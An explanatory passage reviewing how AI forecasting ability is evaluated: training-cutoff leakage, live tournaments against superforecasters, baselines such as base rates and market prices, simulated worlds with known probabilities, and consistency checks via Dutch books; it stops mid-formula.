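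Strict cutoffs are also hard to enforce. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on text from before 1931, that could still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Wrong dates in library records can cause this, as can modern introductions and footnotes in old books. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced their model's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a dating error. Their filter had probably let in late volumes of a long-running series because the catalogue listed the year the series began.

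Luo and colleagues found that at most 0.6% of their model's answers about events after 1913 showed leaked knowledge. But even by the same lenient standard, the model could explain only about 20% of events from before 1913, so its low leakage rate may partly reflect poor recall in general.

Small dated models are useful for comparison, though they can't show how well a leading model forecasts. Yan and colleagues had models label news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price, then compared the labels with the next day's returns. Labels from models whose training ended before the headline's year predicted a difference in returns of 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per standard deviation. Labels from the 2024 model, which could have been trained on what happened next, predicted 33.0. The models had the same design and size, so most of the increase probably came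 from training on later information. This is much clearer evidence than a comparison between a dated model and a larger commercial one, which can't separate differences in ability from differences in memory.

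## Comparing live forecasts with simple rules and human forecasters

Metaculus runs FutureEval, a series of live tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") compete with ten professional forecasters on questions about future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points.

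For a yes-or-no question, the score compares the probabilities the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

A 20-point lead for the professionals means that when the bots gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, the professionals typically gave it about 61%. With a lead of 0.26 points, they gave it 50.1%.

In the spring season described in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes and could not see or copy the professionals' forecasts. Wilson chose the bot team by its results on a separate set of questions, because choosing the bots that did best on the shared questions would have rewarded luck. The professionals led by 1.25 points.

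A p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the teams are 93.5% likely to be equally good. The 95% interval calculated from the gap and the p-value runs from the bots trailing by roughly 6.5 points to leading by roughly 6. The summer result therefore rules out a gap like the one in 2025, but either team could still have a moderate advantage. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

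### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest ask about data series such as share prices and economic statistics. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

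In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute resampled the questions many times to test whether each system could be exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values are too high to reject equal accuracy, but they don't prove it.

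The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and newer systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the market price's squared error, so a forecaster does well by beating the price. This assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2024 as it is now. If prices have become more accurate since then, the adjustment favours the superforecasters.

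Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing machines that keep improving with human results from a single point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute had listed the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The gap is also small in other contests. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in August, but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in such tournaments. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, treats parity on ordinary questions as settled and asks how far it extends to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock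 market crash. These questions depend more directly on knowing what causes what.

### Simple rules as rival forecasters

A strong live record rules out remembered outcomes. But a forecaster could still earn one by following base rates, copying a market price or assuming that things will stay as they are. An evaluator can check by entering each of these rules in the contest as a rival:

- The base-rate rule answers every question with the share of "yes" outcomes among similar questions that resolved before the test.
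- The market rule submits the price at the moment of the forecast. If the prompt contains an older price, that price should be a separate rival.
- The status-quo rule predicts no change. For a number, it repeats the latest value and takes the range from the size of past changes.

For numerical forecasts, the evaluator should also include a standard statistical model that extrapolates from recent values. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, describe such models as strong competitors that need little computation. They cite an experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

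Suppose ten central banks meet next month. Similar banks have changed interest rates at 20% of past meetings, and this time two of the ten do. The model gave a 60% chance of a change to one of those two and 40% to each of the other nine banks. The market gave 60% and 30% to the two that changed and 10% to each of the other eight.

| Forecaster | Chance of a change | Brier score (lower is better) |
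|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% for every bank | 0.250 |
| Status quo | 0% for every bank | 0.200 |
| Model | 60% for one bank, 40% for nine | 0.180 |
| Base rate | 20% for every bank | 0.160 |
| Market price | 60%, 30%, and 10% for eight | 0.073 |

The model comfortably beats a coin flip but loses to the base rate, which uses no information about any particular bank. Its skill score, defined as one minus the ratio of its Brier score to the rival forecast's, is 28% against the coin flip and −12.5% against the base rate.

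Still, the model picked out one bank that changed its rate. If it had lowered all its forecasts by 20 percentage points, it would have scored 0.132 and beaten the base rate. The forecasts had useful discrimination but poor calibration, so losing to the base rate doesn't show that they contained no information about the banks.

A bot may also follow a simple rule because the rule is in its prompt. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, so a cautious forecast from one of these bots may just reflect that advice.

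### Copying the market price

For market questions, ForecastBench's prompt includes a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis, Dominus (2026) compared 527 entries with the market. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better.

This standard is stricter than it looks because the scoring uses the price on the due date, not the older price in the prompt. A forecaster who copied the prompt's price exactly would also lose, by about 0.008 in Brier score. But Dominus calculated the score such a forecaster would get, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better.

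Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market price. Each result is statistically significant if one ignores the other 526 tests. Dominus argues that ignoring them is justified because other people had already singled out these two entries. That reasoning holds for the superforecasters, but Cassi's system was singled out for topping this same leaderboard, so its result may still be partly due to luck.

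The institute also ran its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price. On its index, where higher is better and answering 50% every time scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so their changes to it lowered the score on balance. These models had no search tools, so the result may not apply to the systems at the top of the leaderboard.

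Two well-informed forecasters should often agree, so a model whose forecasts are close to the market price has not necessarily copied it. Dominus makes this point about the 77 sets of forecasts whose correlation with the price was above 0.95. Asking the model again with the price hidden is more informative, provided the model can't look it up. Scoring uncertain questions separately also helps, because about half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves a forecaster little room to improve on it.

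### Giving every model the same evidence

A bot may win by searching better rather than reasoning better. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) separated these abilities in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, using a live benchmark called Prophet Arena. They took events from Kalshi, an American prediction market, and had one search agent collect news about each. Every model received the same news and market prices, and returned a probability for each possible outcome with a short rationale.

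The models forecast each event several times, making each later forecast halfway between the previous one and the close. For an event 16 days away, they made forecasts 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before the close. The market price at each date served as a baseline, which matters because almost any forecaster improves as the answer gets closer.

Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of about 0.006. Yang and colleagues also simulated betting a dollar on whichever side each model favoured more than the market did. GPT-5's bets returned 94 cents per dollar on average, and none of the 23 models and variants broke even, though the margins of error were wide. The models date from 2025, so the method is now more useful than the ranking.

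To see where the accuracy came from, the researchers varied the evidence they gave the models on 100 events. Models did best with both news and prices and worst with neither. They did only slightly worse with prices alone than with both, which again suggests that much of their accuracy came from the market, though the news made results more consistent.

Yang and colleagues also identified three weaknesses in how models used what they knew or received:

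- Faulty recall. Asked about 100 events from before their cutoffs, models often claimed to remember an event and then got it wrong. Almost everything that Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recall about weather and politics was false. In another case, Gemini named the right song at the top of the Billboard chart but treated a chart dated July 15 as the one for July 13. A base rate built from such memories could be wrong, although the researchers did not measure the effect on forecasts.
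- Misread sources. Adding news improved the average score but made some forecasts worse. It seemed to help more in politics than in sports or entertainment. When another model graded the written rationales, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well at extracting evidence, but GPT-5 was clearly better at combining it, with 4.14 out of 5 against 3.19.
- Slow use of new information. Several models beat the market when the event was far away, but the market overtook them as it approached.

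The last result is weaker evidence about reasoning than it seems, because traders can watch a match while betting on it, whereas the models had only what the search agent had found. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts from the final three hours when they ranked the models.

### Differences between subjects and question types

Sports made up 76% of the Prophet Arena events. When Yang and colleagues cut that share to 25% in an earlier sample, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128. Most of that improvement came from easier questions, since the market's score also improved, from 0.188 to 0.149. GPT-5's lead over the market grew from 0.009 to 0.021, which hints that its advantage was larger outside sports. But the rebalanced set had only 152 events, and the margins of error were around 0.014.

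Results also varied by question type. In FutureEval's spring season, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numerical questions but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. Wilson advises against reading much into these figures because there were only nine multiple-choice questions.

AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench's data-series questions in May 2026. Two months later, the institute announced that one system had passed them on market questions. The institute suggests that data-series questions suit language models because looking up figures and establishing base rates helps to answer them, while market questions more often require judgment about one-off events. If so, success on data-series questions is weaker evidence of understanding, and evaluators should take particular care to compare models with statistical methods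 on those questions. Market questions have a different problem, because market prices already reflect other people's judgment.

### Patterns that have stopped

Base rates and trends work until the conditions that produced them change. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* describes three cases in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 relied on a past pattern for too long. FutureSearch sells forecasts, and the questions come from its own dataset.

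The clearest case is a forecast about European Union sanctions on Iran. The EU had amended them in February, April, July and September 2025, and the agent gave a 95% chance of another amendment between October 15 and the end of the year, but none came. The September package had been a comprehensive overhaul timed to a legal deadline in October, so the reason for the earlier activity had gone. The agent noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but decided that a pause would contradict the established pattern.

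The agent treated a short run of dates as a reliable schedule, and a simple rule would have done better. If we assume that the four amendments between January and mid-October came at random times, the chance of at least one more in the remaining two and a half months is about 65%. That forecast is also wrong, but its squared error is 0.42, compared with 0.90 for the agent's.

In another case, the Argentine peso had fallen 6.5% in five days, and the agent gave an 85% chance that it would be down at least 8% by the end of the year. The agent noted in its rationale that an election was six days away and that the incumbent, whose victory would normally strengthen the currency, was leading. The incumbent's side won, and the peso rose about 10% the next day but ended the year down about 5%.

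The agent also gave only a 25% chance that New York's 2025 mayoral election would reach 1.3 million ballots, because none had since 2001. Turnout was 2.2 million. The primary had already drawn as many voters as recent general elections, so the agent should have recognized that past turnout was no longer a reliable upper limit.

FutureSearch found these cases by looking through failures, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on one in twenty of its 95% forecasts. It reports seeing this error more often than the opposite one but gives no counts. A fairer test would begin before the outcomes are known. An evaluator could collect questions with a strong historical pattern and have people mark those where the pattern's cause has ended. A forecaster that tracks causes should depart from the pattern mainly on the marked questions and beat the base-rate rule on them.

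### How many questions are enough

Small samples make it hard to tell whether any of these forecasters is better than another. In FutureEval's spring season, the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 points ahead. Given how much scores varied between questions, a contest of about 100 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points. Detecting a 1-point gap with the same chance would take about 2,600 questions.

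These figures assume that the questions are independent, and often they are not. In the central bank example, a jump in oil prices could affect all ten decisions, so a forecaster who was right about oil would look right ten times. If n questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent questions:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

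If 100 questions fall into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide only about as much information as 18 independent questions. Metaculus gives lower weights to some related questions in its bot tournament, but it gives full weight to all the questions that professional forecasters also answer. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events contain 72,136 yes-or-no outcomes, and Yang and colleagues give each event equal weight so that events with many outcomes don't dominate.

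A single event can affect forecasts made on the same day even when their subjects differ. The superforecasters' market score on ForecastBench is based on 57 resolved questions, all answered on July 21, 2024, so one large surprise soon afterwards could have affected many of them. Evaluators who estimate a margin of error by resampling should therefore resample whole events or whole forecast dates rather than single questions.

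## Forecasting simulated worlds with known probabilities

A real question has only one outcome, which is weak evidence of whether the forecast was right. Suppose a forecaster gives a bank a 20% chance of failing and it fails. The squared error is 0.64, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better. Yet 20% may have been right, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. Using more questions helps only partly. If a forecaster gives each of ten banks a 20% chance of failing and two fail, the forecasts look well calibrated, but perhaps five of the banks had a 40% chance of failing and the other five had no chance.

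A single history also can't show what an intervention would have changed. If a government rescues the bank and it survives, nobody can observe what would have happened without the rescue.

Simulations avoid both problems because researchers can save a simulation partway through and continue it many times from that point. If the bank fails in 200 of 1,000 continuations, its chance of failing was about 20%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. Researchers can then add a rescue at the same point and run the continuations again to measure how much the rescue helps.

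IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, used this idea to test people. Its FOCUS programme asked hundreds of participants how events in complex simulations would have gone if someone had acted differently. Quartz's *how individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes one simulation of a pandemic, which the researchers ran many times with schools open and with schools closed.

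### From a saved state to a score

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, applied the method to 24 language models. For one of their cities, the procedure went as follows:

1. They loaded a city called "bruce" from a city-building game, ran it for 20 game years with no player and saved its complete state.
2. They generated a world report, a text document with the city's current condition (for example, 23,520 residents and one nuclear plant), half-yearly figures since the start and a log of past disasters.
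3. They gave each model the report and a list of questions, such as whether a tornado would strike in the next three years.
4. They continued the saved city 1,000 times, each time with a new seed, the number that determines all the random events. The share of these replays in which a tornado struck is the true probability, q.
5. They compared each model's forecast, f, with q.

The last step removes luck from the score. If an event has probability q, the expected Brier score of a forecast f is

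(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is unavoidable, because even a forecaster who knows q can't know what will happen. Lee and colleagues subtract it and report only the first term, the excess score. For an event with a true probability of 20%, a forecast of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.17, of which 0.01 is the excess score.

Some questions ask for a number, such as the population in ten years. The model answers with five percentiles, and the score compares them with the spread of outcomes across the replays. A perfect set of percentiles again has an excess of zero.

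The models ranged from GPT-4.1 to Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee and colleagues used each model's lowest reasoning level where they could, so the results mostly reflect answers given with little reasoning.

### Scoring rare events

Squared error barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare events. Lee and colleagues therefore score events with a true probability of 5% or less in bits, based on the logarithm of the probability:

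excess bits = q × log₂(q/f) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − f))

The table shows both scores for an event with a true probability of 0.02.

| Forecast | Excess squared error | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.059 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0009 | 0.018 |
| 0.15 | 0.0169 | 0.143 |

If an event's true probability is 0.02, a forecast of 0.001 has a smaller squared error than a forecast of 0.05. But 0.001 understates the probability by a factor of twenty, which could be disastrous for someone deciding whether to build a flood barrier. The score in bits penalises the forecast of 0.001 more than three times as heavily as the forecast of 0.05.

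### Results against simple rivals

Lee and colleagues used three simulators: a city, a strategy game and an epidemic. In each, they compared the models' forecasts with simple ones built mostly from the other simulated worlds of the same kind.

| Questions | Rival forecast | Models that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| City, true probability 5–95% | Average probability for the same question in other cities | 17 of 24 |
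| City, rare events | Same | 16 of 24 |
| City, numbers | Current value plus the typical change in other cities | 11 of 24 |
| Strategy game, true probability 5–95% | Average probability for similar questions in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game, rare events | Same | 9 of 24 |
| Strategy game, numbers | Current value plus the typical change in other games | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game, after a new fact | Average probability in other games, ignoring the fact | 0 of 24 |
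| Epidemic without vaccine | Typical number of infections in other epidemics | 19 of 24 |
| Epidemic without vaccine | Standard epidemic equation | 7 of 24 |
| Epidemic with vaccine | Typical number of infections without a vaccine | 23 of 23 |

### A city with no mayor

The city simulator is Micropolis, the open-source release of the original SimCity. Lee and colleagues saved 15 cities at two points each and asked 3,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 983 had a true probability between 5% and 95%. On these 983, forecasting with the base rate from other cities gave an excess score of 0.071 (lower is better). The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.043.

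The models never saw the other cities, so the 17 models that beat the base rate must have used details of the city in the report. Those details could be shallow cues. For example, a city just below the population limit for its size class is likely to move up a class, and a forecaster can notice this without knowing why cities grow. The numerical questions are a harder test because the comparison forecast also starts from the city's current value, and most models did worse than it.

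In a separate experiment with younger cities, Lee and colleagues removed the history table from the report. The average excess score on questions about numbers rose from 0.065 to 0.115, so the models had relied on the history. They would do this if they were extending trends, but also if they understood the city, because the history contains clues about things the report leaves out, such as the layout of the streets.

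The models may also have learned the game's rules in training, although the outcomes can't have been in the training data, because Lee and colleagues generated the replays themselves. To measure this, the researchers gave each model 206 statements about the program to mark as true, false or unknown. Models that scored higher on this test also did better on the mid-range forecasting questions, with a rank correlation of 0.81, or 0.59 after adjusting for general capability. For rare events, the adjusted correlation was only 0.12. We would expect the mid-range result if models used the rules to forecast, but a correlation across 24 models can't establish that they did. Claude Fable drafted the statements and also scored highest on them.

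Knowing the rules is part of understanding a game, so a good forecast can still be evidence of understanding when the model already knows them. But it is weaker evidence that the model could forecast an unfamiliar world. Lee and colleagues suggest withholding some of a simulator's rules to see whether models can work them out.

### Why rare events look too likely

All 24 models overestimated the probability of rare events in the city. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the true average was 1.5%. None beat a constant forecast of 5%, although choosing that constant would have required knowing that no event in the set had a probability above 5%.

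Models' overestimates of rare disasters come partly from how the questions were selected, so they don't by themselves show that models fail to grasp how rare disasters are. Suppose two cities have identical reports, but details found only in the saved state make the true chance of a flood 2% in one and 18% in the other. The best possible forecast for both is 10%. Only the first city's question counts as a rare event, so even the best possible forecast appears too high. For the same reason, the base rate averaged 17% on the strategy game's rare events, when the true average was 2%.

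The number of questions per prompt also matters. In a test with eight models and five cities, the average excess was 0.241 bits when each prompt contained one question and 0.100 when it contained 50. The formatting instructions included the sample values 0.65 and 0.03. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to 24.5% of questions when each prompt contained one, but to only 1.9% when each contained two. It probably copied the number from the instructions, which is pattern matching in a literal sense. Removing all the 0.65 answers reduced the single-question average only to 0.208, so copying explains a small part of the difference.

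Models with higher general capability overestimated less. They may understand disasters better, or they may just tend to give lower numbers. The strategy game gives a reason to suspect the latter.

### A strategy game that changes after the opening

In Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the Civilization series, five computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Lee and colleagues saved eight games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times to turn 210. They then selected 750 questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 5% to 95%.

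The base rate from other games had an excess score of 0.074, where lower is better. The best model scored 0.103, and the models averaged 0.141. No model beat answering 50% every time, which scored 0.075, though the even spread of true probabilities favours that answer. The models' forecasts also correlated weakly with the true probabilities, at 0.27 for the highest model compared with 0.47 for the base rate.

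The models' errors depended on the type of question. When asked whether one civilization would be ahead of another, the models were neither too high nor too low on average, and their forecasts followed the true probabilities most closely. When asked whether an event would happen or a quantity would reach some level, they were too low by 21 to 26 percentage points. After turn 60, most civilizations grow strongly and start capturing each other's cities, which had rarely happened before. The models seem to have understood who was ahead but expected the quiet opening to continue. FutureSearch described similar failures, in which agents relied on a pattern after its cause was gone.

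Missing information can worsen a forecast's score. The replays continue from the full saved game, while the report contains no map. If a detail missing from the report makes the true probability 90% in some games and 10% in others, the best forecast is 50%, and its excess score is 0.16 every time. But the missing map can't explain why the models scored worse than the base rate, which uses almost nothing about the particular game. The models lacked a good estimate of how such games usually develop, which the base rate takes from the results of the other seven games.

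People who don't know the game may do no better. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) asked ten people for numerical forecasts. Their average forecast had an error of 0.154, about the same as the 0.152 from spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers. In the same paper, nine models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so misreading is unlikely to explain the models' errors.

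More reasoning helped only a little. Lee and colleagues raised the reasoning setting of seven models by one level and tested them on 200 questions. Five models improved, by at most 0.022, and all seven still did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. Higher settings might help more.

Nine models beat the base rate on rare events, but they were the nine with the lowest average forecasts for these events. Models with low forecasts for rare events also gave low forecasts for mid-range events, which worsened their scores there. Model rankings on the two kinds of events were negatively correlated (−0.70). A good score on rare events alone may therefore show only that a model gives low forecasts for everything.

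### Updating on a new fact

Researchers can also use replays to check how a forecast should change when the forecaster learns something. Lee and colleagues asked a question about the strategy game, revealed one fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a civilization had lost at least three cities, and asked again. The correct second answer is the share of replays with the predicted outcome among those in which that fact is true. Probability theory limits which combinations of answers are consistent, but checking whether the answers are correct requires the replays.

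In replays where a civilization loses three cities, its neighbours are probably strong, so the loss is evidence about the neighbours' strength as well as a cause of later events. The test therefore measures forecasts of P(Y | X), not P(Y | do(X)).

In 185 of the 400 pairs of question and fact, the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points. On these pairs, each model moved its forecast in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. The new information caused most of this movement. Forecasts moved by 18.7 points on average when the researchers revealed a fact, and by 2.7 points when they asked the same questions again without revealing anything.

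But the forecasts often moved by the wrong amount. Across all 400 pairs, they moved by an average of 17 points, while the true probabilities shifted by only 7. Lee and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean every update was too large, because the errors varied with the kind of fact. Overall, the updates left accuracy almost unchanged. They did the most harm when the fact concerned the quantity being forecast, such as a loss of three cities when the question was how many cities a civilization would have later. For facts of this kind, 23 of the 24 models would have done better to keep their first forecast. A forecaster might behave this way if it recognised that a fact was relevant but had no good estimate of how much it mattered.

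An improved score after an update isn't reliable evidence of understanding either. Suppose the true probability is 50% and an irrelevant fact leaves it there. A model that moves from 30% to 40% reduces its squared error from 0.04 to 0.01, although it had no reason to move. Something like this may have happened in the experiment. For 36 pairs, the fact concerned a civilization the question wasn't about, yet 21 of the 24 models improved. An evaluator should therefore also compare the change in the forecast with the change in the true probability.

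The models' main problem was their initial forecasts. A forecaster who knew the true probability before learning the new fact, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015. The best model did worse, scoring 0.089 even after its update.

### A vaccine in an epidemic

The third simulator, Starsim, models the spread of a disease from person to person. Lee and colleagues created four regions of 5,000 people each that differ only in how easily the disease spreads. The language model reads a report on the first 20 days and has to predict how many more people will be infected by day 40 or day 60. In another version of the question, the region vaccinates 25%, 50% or 90% of its people on day 21. Because the experimenter imposes the vaccination, this version tests P(Y | do(X)).

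In the region where the disease spreads most slowly, 431 people have been infected by day 20, and 327 of them are still infectious. The standard epidemic equations need only these numbers and the disease parameters in the report:

new infections per day = β × S × I / N

recoveries per day = I / 10

S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number who are infectious, N is the population, and β is the number of contacts per day times the chance of infection at each contact. Here β is 6 × 0.03 = 0.18, which gives about 54 new infections on the first day, when about 33 people recover. Repeating this calculation for each day gives a forecast within 12% of the median replay for every question without a vaccine.

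Only seven of the 24 models beat this forecast, even though it is a single number with no allowance for uncertainty. This time the report contained every number the equations need, so missing information does not explain the result. The most likely explanation is that most models did not do the calculation, perhaps because they were answering quickly. In an earlier run at the default reasoning levels, the average error with a vaccine was 0.47, compared with 0.65 at the lowest levels. However, Lee and colleagues scored both runs against an older set of replays, and the runs may have differed in other ways.

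With the vaccine, all 23 models that answered every question beat the forecast that ignored it, but almost any reduction in predicted infections would have done so. More informatively, 22 of the 23 did better than they would have by reusing their own forecast without the vaccine. Still, a crude rule that reduces infections in proportion to the share of people vaccinated could achieve this too. The table compares that rule, starting from the correct figure without a vaccine, with the median replay at day 60.

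| Region | Infections without vaccine | With half vaccinated | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest spread | 2,824 | 494 | 1,412 |
| Fastest spread | 866 | 450 | 433 |

The rule works well for the fastest epidemic, where nearly 4,000 people have already had the disease and the vaccine mainly protects those who receive it. In the slowest epidemic, it predicts almost three times too many infections, because vaccinated people also stop passing the disease to others and the outbreak fades. By a rough calculation, the rule's excess score on this question is about 3, while the median model scored 0.41 and the worst scored 4.61. Most models therefore did much better than the rule, which is fairly good evidence that they partly accounted for how vaccination slows transmission.

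Models that forecast the epidemic well without a vaccine did not always forecast it well with one. GPT-5.4 Nano ranked first without a vaccine but 18th of 23 with one, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from fifth to first. The exact ranks are unreliable because only eight questions involved no vaccine, but an evaluator who used only those questions could have picked the wrong model.

Another set of questions was about which of two regions would have more infections in total. Without a vaccine, the region ahead on day 20 always stayed ahead. When that region vaccinated 90% of its people, it always fell behind, but when it vaccinated 10% to 20%, it nearly always kept its lead. A forecaster has to judge the size of vaccination's effect to get both vaccine sets right.

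| Model | 90% vaccinated, lead changes (excess bits) | 10–20% vaccinated, lead holds (excess bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.004 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.530 | 0.036 |
| o4-mini | 0.052 | 1.077 |

Answering 50% every time would give a loss of 1 bit in the first set and about 0.9 in the second. GPT-4.1's forecasts seem to follow the rule that the leader stays ahead regardless of the vaccine, and o4-mini's the rule that any vaccine reverses the order. Either model would look competent if tested only on the set that fits its rule. Lee and colleagues leave these questions out of their main results because a fixed rule solves each set, but no single fixed rule solves both, so the two sets are useful together. Each set has eight questions, which is enough to expose a crude rule but too few to measure skill precisely.

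### Measles and other evidence from outside the simulations

Lee and colleagues examined whether models that forecast well in simulated worlds also forecast real events well. They combined all their main scores into one ranking of the models and compared it with three rankings based on real events. The correlation was 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval, 0.86 with Prophet Arena and 0.37 with ForecastBench. General capability could explain much of this agreement, since more capable models tend to do better at most things. Adjusting for it lowered the correlations to 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, none of which was statistically distinguishable from zero.

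Forecasts tended to be too low in both the strategy game and real measles data. If a model's 75th percentile is right, the outcome should exceed it at most 25% of the time. In the strategy game, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded it 55.8% of the time on average. Lee and colleagues looked for the same error in weekly counts of measles cases from US states between 1928 and 1962. They gave 28 models the start of an outbreak and asked for later values. After 20 weeks, the outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, and the rate was above 25% for every model.

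Most of the measles prompts contained only numbers, with no mention of the disease, so the models couldn't be expected to apply what they know about contagion to those prompts. But labeling the numbers as measles cases did not remove the error. On a smaller matched set, the error rate was 85.5% without the label and 91.8% with it.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the error. Lee and colleagues chose outbreaks that became fairly large and started the forecasts before the peak, which they could locate only because they had the whole season's data. Even a forecaster who correctly allowed for outbreaks that fade early would have been too low on these outbreaks. Their first hypothesis, that the lower percentiles would be too high, also failed, and they found this pattern afterward while checking several percentiles.

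The measles result still shows that an error found in a simulated game can also appear in real data. The causes may differ, because the game's dynamics change after its opening, while an epidemic grows faster as more people become infectious. Lee and colleagues suggest training models on simulated worlds to correct such errors, but nobody has tested whether the improvement would extend to real forecasts.

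## Checking that related forecasts agree

An evaluator can catch some errors in a model's forecasts by checking whether the probabilities of related events are consistent. If a model gives a party a 60% chance of winning and a 55% chance of not winning, at least one of these numbers is wrong, whatever the result. The check doesn't require the true probabilities, which are unknown outside simulations because nobody can rerun a real election 1,000 times. It doesn't require outcomes either, so evaluators can use it now, even on questions about 2050.

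A forecaster that answers related questions from one picture of the situation will automatically give forecasts that agree. Suppose it generates 100 ways the coming year could go, and a war ends by June in 30 of them. The war must then have ended by December in at least 30 of them. A forecaster that reacts to the wording of each question could give the war a lower chance of ending by December than by June.

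An evaluator writes a set of related questions and asks each one in a separate session, so that the model can't see its other answers. The evaluator then checks whether the answers follow the rules of probability. In the table, A and B stand for any two events.

| Linked questions | Rule | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| A; not A | They add up to 100% | 60%, 55% |
| A in two different wordings | They are equal | 40%, 55% |
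| A by June; A by December | The later deadline is at least as likely | 30%, 25% |
| A; B; both | "Both" is no likelier than either event alone, and no less likely than P(A) + P(B) − 100% | 70%, 80%, 40% |
| A; B; both; at least one | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) | 50%, 40%, 20%, 60% |
| A; B if A happens; both | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 50%, 60%, 40% |
| A; A if B happens; A if B doesn't | The first lies between the other two | 50%, 80%, 60% |

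### How a bettor could profit

Say A is a central bank cutting its interest rate in March, and B is house prices rising this year. A model gives A a 50% chance, B a 60% chance if A happens, and both together a 40% chance. These answers conflict, because 0.5 × 0.6 is 0.3. To see what the conflict could cost, treat the probabilities as prices for tickets that pay $1. A bettor can then do three things:

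1. Sell the model a ticket on "both" for 40 cents.
2. Buy a ticket on "B if A" for 60 cents, which the model refunds if A doesn't happen.
3. Buy six tenths of a ticket on A for 30 cents.

| What happens | "Both" | "B if A" | "A" | Bettor's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −60¢ | +40¢ | +30¢ | +10¢ |
| A without B | +40¢ | −60¢ | +30¢ | +10¢ |
| No A | +40¢ | 0 | −30¢ | +10¢ |

The bettor gains 10 cents in every case. Statisticians call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a Dutch book exists exactly when no single probability distribution fits all the forecasts.

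Ten cents isn't a usable measure by itself, since nothing stops the bettor from placing the same bets a million times. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore imagine a market whose prices move as the bettor trades, and measure the largest profit the bettor can guarantee there. For the conditional rule, with a = P(A), b = P(B given A) and c = P(A and B), this profit is

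V = −2 ln(√(abc) + √((1 − ab)(1 − c)))

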